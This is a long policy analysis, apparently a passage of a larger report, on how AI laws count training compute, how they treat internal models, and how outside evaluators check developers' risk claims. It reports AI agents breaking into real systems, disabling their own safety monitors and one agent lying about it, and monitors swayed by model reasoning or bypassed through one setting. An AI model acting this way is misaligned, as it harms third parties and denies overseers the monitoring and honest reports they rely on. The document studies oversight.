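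### How the laws count computation

Legislators used training computation to decide which models to regulate because developers can estimate it before training begins. It also used to be a fair guide to how capable a model would be.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. SB 53 counts the computing operations used in both, along with those used for fine-tuning and any other material change that a developer makes to an earlier model. The total can therefore pass the law's threshold of 10^26 operations long after release. Suppose a developer uses 0.7 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.2 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning. The total is 0.9 × 10^26, so the model is not a frontier model. If the developer adds another 0.2 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning six months later, the total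 reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated model is a frontier model.

If the developer instead uses the old model to write training material for a new one, and trains the new one from scratch with 0.6 × 10^26 operations, the count under SB 53 appears to start again from zero. SB 53 adds up the computation used on a model and its predecessors, and a model trained from scratch has no predecessor, however much it learned from the old one's output. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include the computation used to generate synthetic training data. New York's legislators planned a separate threshold for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, but removed it before the state's own act became final.

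The revenue test has a built-in delay. A company that earned $100 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 does not count as large until January 2027, even if it had one of the most powerful models in the world for most of 2026.

### Anthropic's figures

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for pacing AI development. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes data on the company's models that developers rarely share. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had long overestimated the figure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, cites a clarification from Anthropic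 co-founder Sam McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning.

If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are probably not frontier models under California's definition. This is uncertain because SB 53 also counts the operations used to train any earlier model that a new one builds on, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's totals do. Anthropic very likely still counts as a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, guesses that its largest models used more than 10^26 operations.

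But the duties in SB 53 depend on the model as well as the company. For a model below the law's threshold, a developer does not have to publish a report or give the state a summary of internal risks, and the law only encourages it to report incidents. Anthropic publishes detailed test results for its models anyway, and did so for one called Mythos before releasing it, but California cannot require this for a model below the threshold.

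A regulator would not have found the problem in public estimates. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI. Computation is also only a loose guide to ability. In Anthropic's version of an index of model capabilities, GPT-4.5 scores 137, while OpenAI's o3, which is not among the three, scores 149.

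Outside estimates can be badly off. Nesov had guessed that one of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the legal threshold. After Anthropic's statement, he considered a quarter of that, 0.75 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. This is partly because chips perform two to four times as many calculations per second in a less precise number format. Someone who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, still has to guess the format.

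The threshold also weakens without anyone trying to avoid it. Nesov estimates that methods which became available in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. A model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations then needs 10^26, and after another gain of the same size it needs about 0.33 × 10^26 and the law no longer covers it. Banks had to relabel a loan, or dig a hole in a field, to move it to another category, while AI developers only have to keep improving their methods, as they would anyway.

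### Moving the line

SB 53 anticipates this to some extent. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the definitions. The web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, lists what the department must consider, including whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's statement. The legislature would have to make any change. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that provision.

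The European Commission has broader reach than California. Its ordinary threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it can also designate models below that level. A Claude model that took 0.75 × 10^26 operations would exceed the European threshold but not California's.

California could lower its computation threshold to 10^25 without burdening start-ups much, because the heavier duties depend on the separate revenue test. It could also copy NAMA, which took nearly everything a borrower owed a bank. If a company met the revenue test and had trained one frontier model, the law would apply to all its general models, so a dispute over one model's computation would matter much less. This would add paperwork for models that are probably harmless, just as NAMA's rule brought in loans that were still performing.

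### Models that stay inside the company

A company's strongest model may be one it does not sell. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, identifies three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic chose to publish the charts.

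Internal models can carry different risks from public ones. Kwon and Casper describe companies using versions that lack the product's safeguards and comply with any request. Such a model may be able to read and change the company's code or start training other models. Since companies use their best models to develop the next ones, a fault in an internal model could affect later products.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both mention internal use, which many rules ignore. But both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report is not due until then. For internal models, the state receives the confidential summary. A company's framework must also provide for a risk review before the company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines "extensively". A model could move from experiments to everyday work without it being clear when the review is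 due.

Information from developers can also go out of date. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. Each change may be too small to count as material under the company's own criteria, but together the changes may make the system much more capable by March. A quarterly summary would then describe an outdated version of the system.

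In the EU, it is less certain that the law applies to internal models. Kwon and Casper argue that it usually should, since building a model into a system for a company's "own use" probably counts as putting it on the market. They also argue that the exemption for scientific research should not cover commercial development. This reading is untested, and even if it is right, the detailed reports are tied to market release. For an internal model, the Commission mainly receives the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

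Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest what the summaries should contain, since neither SB 53 nor the EU code is specific. Among other things, they would ask how long a model works without human direction, what share of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors. Companies would also report scores on standard tests after each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The most sensitive answers would go only to regulators or trusted third parties. A list like this would make it easier to compare developers and notice omissions, though developers would still be supplying the answers themselves.

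Anthropic has started to publish some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

### Needing information to ask for information

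A regulator normally establishes that a law applies to a company, demands information, judges whether the company has complied and then enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper point out that this order doesn't work for internal models. Whether the law applies depends on the model's computation, abilities and uses, but the regulator has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

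Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only in-house and sends California nothing. To win a fine, the attorney general has to show that the model crossed the threshold, and the proof is in the company's training records. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to see those records. The attorney general could investigate, but would first need a reason to suspect this company. Customers, researchers or competitors might provide that reason if the model were public, but nobody outside the company has used it.

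Strong powers do not by themselves solve the problem that regulators know less than developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 that has not become law, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would have to know which developer to ask. The bill's ban on deployment would apply only when a model leaves the company's custody, so a developer that kept its model in-house could ignore the demand for years without anyone noticing.

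New York's register identifies the large developers, so the state can see when a company known to train big models has not filed. But it does not list a company's internal models or describe what they can do. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold. This is more useful because it concerns a particular model. Both rules depend on companies coming forward, and a company that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold, or wants to be treated as if it were, will not notify the regulator.

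A developer's employees and the operators of its computing clusters sometimes have information that regulators need. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities, if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who runs the training and knows how much computation it took may not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law still applies. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters, giving the state a possible source of records besides the developer. Such a rule would help less where developers own their data centres.

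A regulator can insist on seeing a company's records when the company needs something from the state. A company needs a licence before it can run a nuclear reactor, and inspectors then work on site. Drug companies must submit their trial plans before they test a new medicine on people. AMCs had a similar advantage, since a bank had to open its files before it could sell its loans or receive public capital. The European Commission can also withhold market access from a developer that wants to sell a model in the EU. But a developer that keeps a model for its own use isn't asking the state for anything, so the regulator has no such opportunity to demand its records.

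## How developers' own assessments have held up

NAMA learned how far Irish banks had overstated property values by ordering new valuations of many of the properties. Nobody has done anything similar for frontier AI, but in 2025 and 2026 outsiders could compare a few developers' accounts with other evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament showed when OpenAI learned of a break-in by one of its agents. Campaigners questioned whether Google had properly assessed an upgraded model.

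A developer's account can be false, late or mistaken. A false statement contradicts facts that the company had when it made the statement. The company may not have lied, because it may not know what is in its own files, as happened with the Irish banks. A late statement is true but does not arrive in time for the people who needed it to act on it. A mistaken estimate was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but later evidence went against it.

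### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, will help cause a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the passages it meant to withhold from the public, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

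METR had similar access when Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and it agreed with Anthropic about the risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

The next review went worse for Anthropic. The company had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) called the survey evidence inadequate because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. By the definition above, this was a false statement, though a minor one, and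 nothing suggests it was deliberate.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests had found that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic's conclusion therefore held up, although the argument it gave did not support it. METR also published a review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, but recommended that readers use its review of the original.

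Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had by 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company thought AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This time METR received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

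Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy defines dramatic acceleration as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

METR separately estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase in pace (as summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The range extends both below and above the threshold, which is twice the earlier pace.

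METR's estimate can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the threshold falls in the middle of the estimate's range. Anthropic's statement was about July and METR's estimate was about October, so both could be right. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In a filing for a share sale that same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If Anthropic's August judgement was wrong, it misestimated a quantity that nobody can measure precisely.

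### What the reviewers could not do

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

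METR had much less access for another review of the August report, published two weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A reviewer with only the report can find gaps in its argument but has little chance of finding facts the company left out. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions.

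Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The May and November reviews are evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, since it published disagreements that Anthropic would presumably rather have avoided. They don't rule out that METR softened its wording, and the public never sees a review that a developer vetoes.

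Anthropic has since widened METR's access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The terms of the earlier reviews are therefore a poor guide to how the next ones will work.

### A search that missed one incident

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside company. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

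Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company first counted three break-ins. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found tests with internet access that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

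The July count was a wrong estimate because Anthropic made a mistake in choosing which transcripts to search. The planned review helped correct the estimate before METR had read those transcripts, because someone had to gather the files for an outside reviewer.

The wider search has a weakness of its own, since Claude was checking Claude's work. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that, in the same assessment, an automated monitor flagged only 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it could not. The model had convinced itself that its actions were acceptable, and its reasoning swayed the monitor too. If Claude read similar reasoning during the wider search, it could have cleared some break-ins for the same reason.

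Anthropic's explanation changed too. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A company that blamed only the configuration mistake would have fixed the test without changing the model. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened.

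### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

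| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | up to 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government on 10 September | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office hearing of it | 9 |

OpenAI found the break-in by reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs. It then emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. In the email, OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" but did say that a model had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of its program files and created a test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

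*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information for their investigations. The government set up a taskforce, which will also consider whether the break-in was a crime.

The statement came late, and the table suggests that each stage was delayed for a different reason. A legal deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident, such as California's 15-day limit, could have shortened only the middle stage. The longest stage depended on how soon OpenAI looked at its own records. The government caused the delay in the last stage, though a phone call from OpenAI would probably have shortened it.

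In July other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, says the models were taking a test of their hacking ability at the time. According to people familiar with the investigation, quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the attack lasted days, and OpenAI noticed it only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. Developers can't report attacks they haven't noticed, and Hugging Face knew about this one before OpenAI did.

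OpenAI has less of an excuse in another case. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI's silence wasn't a false statement, but anyone who judged its record that summer by what it had published would have missed an incident much like the attack on Hugging Face.

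### Agents that switched off their monitors

OpenAI was quicker to disclose problems in October. On the 20th it described two cases from that month in which agents doing routine coding work had weakened the systems that monitor them (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app, turned off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

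OpenAI therefore published within 17 days, whereas it took 83 days to write to the Australian government. The shorter delay is a little less impressive than it looks, because these events happened inside OpenAI's own systems, where they should be easier to spot. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The agents might have followed their instructions too zealously, or they might have a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring switched off.

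In the Astra case, the agent made a false statement to the programmer, and OpenAI disclosed it. This complicates the distinction between false and mistaken accounts. AI agents now do much of the coding and checking inside developers. If a developer bases its risk assessment on an agent's untrue report, the assessment will be false even if every employee acted honestly. The Irish banks' computer systems caused a similar problem, but they did not produce plausible denials.

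### What earlier assessments had said about such behaviour

Some warnings held up. Anthropic pointed out that it had already described both faults behind its four break-ins in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. These count as warnings against its own interest, because it had no obvious commercial reason to advertise that its models reason their way into harmful acts. But the warnings described a tendency without quantifying it, so a reader could have learned that a break-in was possible but could hardly have predicted four.

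METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In June, METR (2026) concluded that it would be very hard for then-current models to disable or fool Anthropic's monitors, provided the monitors could also see the models' notes.

The October cases don't refute this, because they involved newer models at a different company. They also fall outside METR's question, which was whether a model could deliberately evade monitors without being caught. OpenAI's agents may have switched off their monitors as a side effect of an ordinary job. Anthropic's result is a bigger problem for METR's view, because a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far less than one that could not.

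OpenAI's earlier position looks weaker. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by the campaign group The Midas Project, Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's own framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts thought the wording was clear.

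Five months later, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for days. They were newer models, so the attack doesn't prove that the company had misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex. But it does illustrate a flaw in the rule as OpenAI read it. A safeguard may never apply if the developer must first establish that a model has an ability the developer can't measure.

### Whether Deep Think needed a new assessment

Google's dispute with the same campaigners was about when an old assessment stops being valid. On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on each problem. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

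The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the new Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after Deep Think's release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had probably been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro already.

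The inference is reasonable but unproven. Extra computing time can raise a test score without any change to the model, so even a jump of 53 points doesn't show that Google had swapped models. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was handling users' requests between 12 and 19 February, the first reply was false. Google could settle the matter by showing its records for those dates, but nobody outside the company can demand them.

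If it was the old model, the first reply was true but did not answer the question, because the framework refers to capabilities and performance, and performance had clearly risen on at least one test. The second reply was relevant, but Google does not appear to have published the extra evaluations. The campaigners had only public information, and no independent body could rule on the dispute.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar argument about which models a limit covered. It had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. Outsiders could see this conflict because the commitment and the test result were both public, whereas with Deep Think they could only guess whether there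 was one.

### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases can't show how often developers understate their risks, because they aren't a random sample. METR reviewed reports that a developer had agreed to show it, and a campaign group that looks for broken promises will mostly report those. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of reviews that use non-public information. Outsiders therefore don't know how many assessments contained errors that nobody found, or how many they would have found accurate if they had checked.

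Counting errors would also penalise openness. Most of the errors described here are Anthropic's because it let an outsider look and published the findings. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists reasons its conclusions might be wrong, for example that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed a gap it had missed for eleven months in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk as a result.

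A company that discloses nothing has a cleaner record than one that reports its own problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with publishing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, and assumes that it did not leave out the worst.

The most important statements are the hardest to test. Anthropic and METR both judged the risk of catastrophe from particular models to be low or very low, and no catastrophe has followed. This is consistent with their judgments but only weakly confirms them. If each of ten models had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 99% chance that none did. If each had a 1 in 20 chance, which is not very low, there would still be a 60% chance that none did.

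Most of the errors described here made the developer look safer than it was, just as the banks' errors usually favoured the banks. But this evidence has the same bias as the evidence on the banks, since none of these outsiders was looking for risks that a developer had exaggerated. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's safety policy, said that an earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think that the company had made unreasonable calls as a result.

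## Checking the developer's figures

Most of the checks NAMA made on the Irish banks' figures resemble checks that people have proposed or tried on AI developers. The match is an analogy, because people who design AI audits mostly borrow from financial auditing and nuclear inspection, not from bad banks.

### The same questions for every developer

When a bank skipped an awkward item in NAMA's template, the gap was visible, but a topic missing from a developer's summary for California may go unnoticed. The closest AI equivalent to the template so far is the questionnaire that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered for METR's early 2026 review of their internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers on capabilities, internal use and monitoring included information missing from the companies' public documents.

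A template helps only if the answers are specific enough to be proved wrong. An evaluator can check a claim that a company's monitors read 99% of its agents' actions, but not a claim that its monitoring is robust. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders have done little verification partly because companies have made few claims precise enough to verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the whole assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. A regulator could write the list of claims itself, though the developer could still fill it in wrongly, as the Irish banks did when they overstated how many loans produced income.

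### A second opinion

When NAMA doubted a valuation, it ordered a new one. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were only partly comparable, because METR mostly judged Anthropic's own evidence. Rerunning the developer's tests would be a closer equivalent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to rerun a sample, which would expose results that a company had picked because they looked good.

Repeating a test does not help if the test measures the wrong thing, as when Indonesia's valuers rechecked the shrimp farm using the same assumption about the economy. The evaluator therefore has to be free to choose its own method. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors write down their questions and criteria before they see any results, whereas NAMA's replacement valuers saw the figure they were replacing.

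KPMG checked that NAMA's valuers treated similar properties alike. Comparing AI developers also requires a single assessor, or at least a single standard. METR put the four companies that answered its questionnaire through the same exercise, which makes it easier to notice when one company's "low risk" rests on thinner evidence than another's. If different auditors assess different companies, someone has to compare the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would set standards, check audits (for example by having a second auditor repeat one with the same access) and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

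### A duty of care

The Irish banks' valuers owed NAMA a duty of care, but proposals for AI focus more on the risk that the developer will sue the evaluator. An auditor has far less money than the company it audits, and Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most useful. They recommend a safe harbour, which is legal protection for people who test in good faith under agreed rules. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also favoured safe harbours for outside evaluators in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested.

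The law could both protect evaluators from the developer when they report a danger and make them answer to the regulator when they carelessly report that there is none. Their duty would have to cover the quality of their work, such as whether they ran the tests they described, and not the outcome. No evaluator could pay for a catastrophe, and a firm facing such a bill would refuse the job.

### Four levels of assurance

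Readers of an audit need to know how hard the auditor looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four levels, with rough costs that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
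| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, computing records, staff | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and checks on the chips | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

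A level 1 auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself and checks that the model it examined is the one that users get. That check could have settled the dispute over whether Google's new Deep Think still ran on the older model. Level 2 also includes records of computing use, but the researchers warn that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust claims about computation. So an ordinary audit might not establish whether a model had crossed California's threshold.

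Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They thought that with quick investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

The lower levels can catch sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud. They would still be useful, since some of the Irish banks' worst figures were probably just sloppy.

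Brundage and colleagues would also audit the whole company, because an accurate audit of a well-controlled public product could be misleading about a company that has a riskier model in-house. NAMA took nearly everything a borrower owed for a similar reason. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, much as the British Treasury assumed heavier losses wherever RBS could not supply data.

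### Evaluators who stay

A buyer of loans can finish its checks before it pays. The obvious equivalent for AI is to test a model just before release, as outside evaluators have often done. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also miss models that a company uses only in-house, since these have no release date.

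Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to work in the developer's offices, with the same kind of access as employees who do similar work. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff at the largest American banks.

Evaluators had tried this twice by September 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors skipped it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They planned to stay two days but needed six. They could not question the model involved, and there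 was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The plan that Charnock and colleagues recommend goes much further:

- **Scope:** Evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended.
- **Access:** They see the same systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors. The company grants further requests unless it can give a specific reason not to.
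- **Timing:** They stay permanently and investigate more closely after a serious incident or a major change.
- **Reports:** They publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company may remove sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and the evaluators state whether the cuts affect their conclusions.
- **Escalation:** They take serious concerns to a named senior employee and then to the board. Going to the government would come later, because developers may not volunteer for it.

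Permanent access costs more than visits, but it leaves no gaps between checks and lets evaluators confirm that a repair still works months later. If permanent access isn't possible yet, the researchers suggest regular reviews without a fixed end date. They also discuss surprise visits, which food and drug inspectors use. A company cannot tidy up before a surprise visit, but it would have to arrange rooms, laptops and supervision at short notice.

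The three-month reports follow the same schedule as the summaries of internal risk that large developers send California. The state could compare the two, which would give it an independent check that its own law does not provide.

### Who pays and who chooses

Irish banks paid for NAMA's checks, but NAMA chose the reviewers. AI developers usually choose their own reviewers. Under the Accord they are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and the Illinois law leaves each large developer to hire the firm that does its yearly audit.

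An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on its findings still wants the next contract. In other industries, auditors treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A specialist firm that audited only the six companies Reuters named, for equal fees, would get 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues mention several other ways to pay auditors, including payment by insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. They do not choose one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

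Evaluators have different rules about payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients for a fair market price and never ties it to the result. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the non-profit is accepting no payment for its six weeks at OpenAI, which is providing the computing power and equipment. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

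An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it. Under the same agreement, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, may disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

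OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That judgement seems fair, given Transluce's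 own description.

A regulator could remove much of the problem by choosing the evaluator and billing the developer, as NAMA in effect did. It could also rotate evaluators to keep them from growing too close to the company, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' off-site coworkers could review the findings instead.

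### Secrets on both sides

Developers worry that evaluators will leak training methods or model weights. Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than remote access, which sends login details over the internet. The company can issue its own laptops, log what evaluators open, screen the notes they take away, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. But rules can't stop evaluators from remembering what they overhear.

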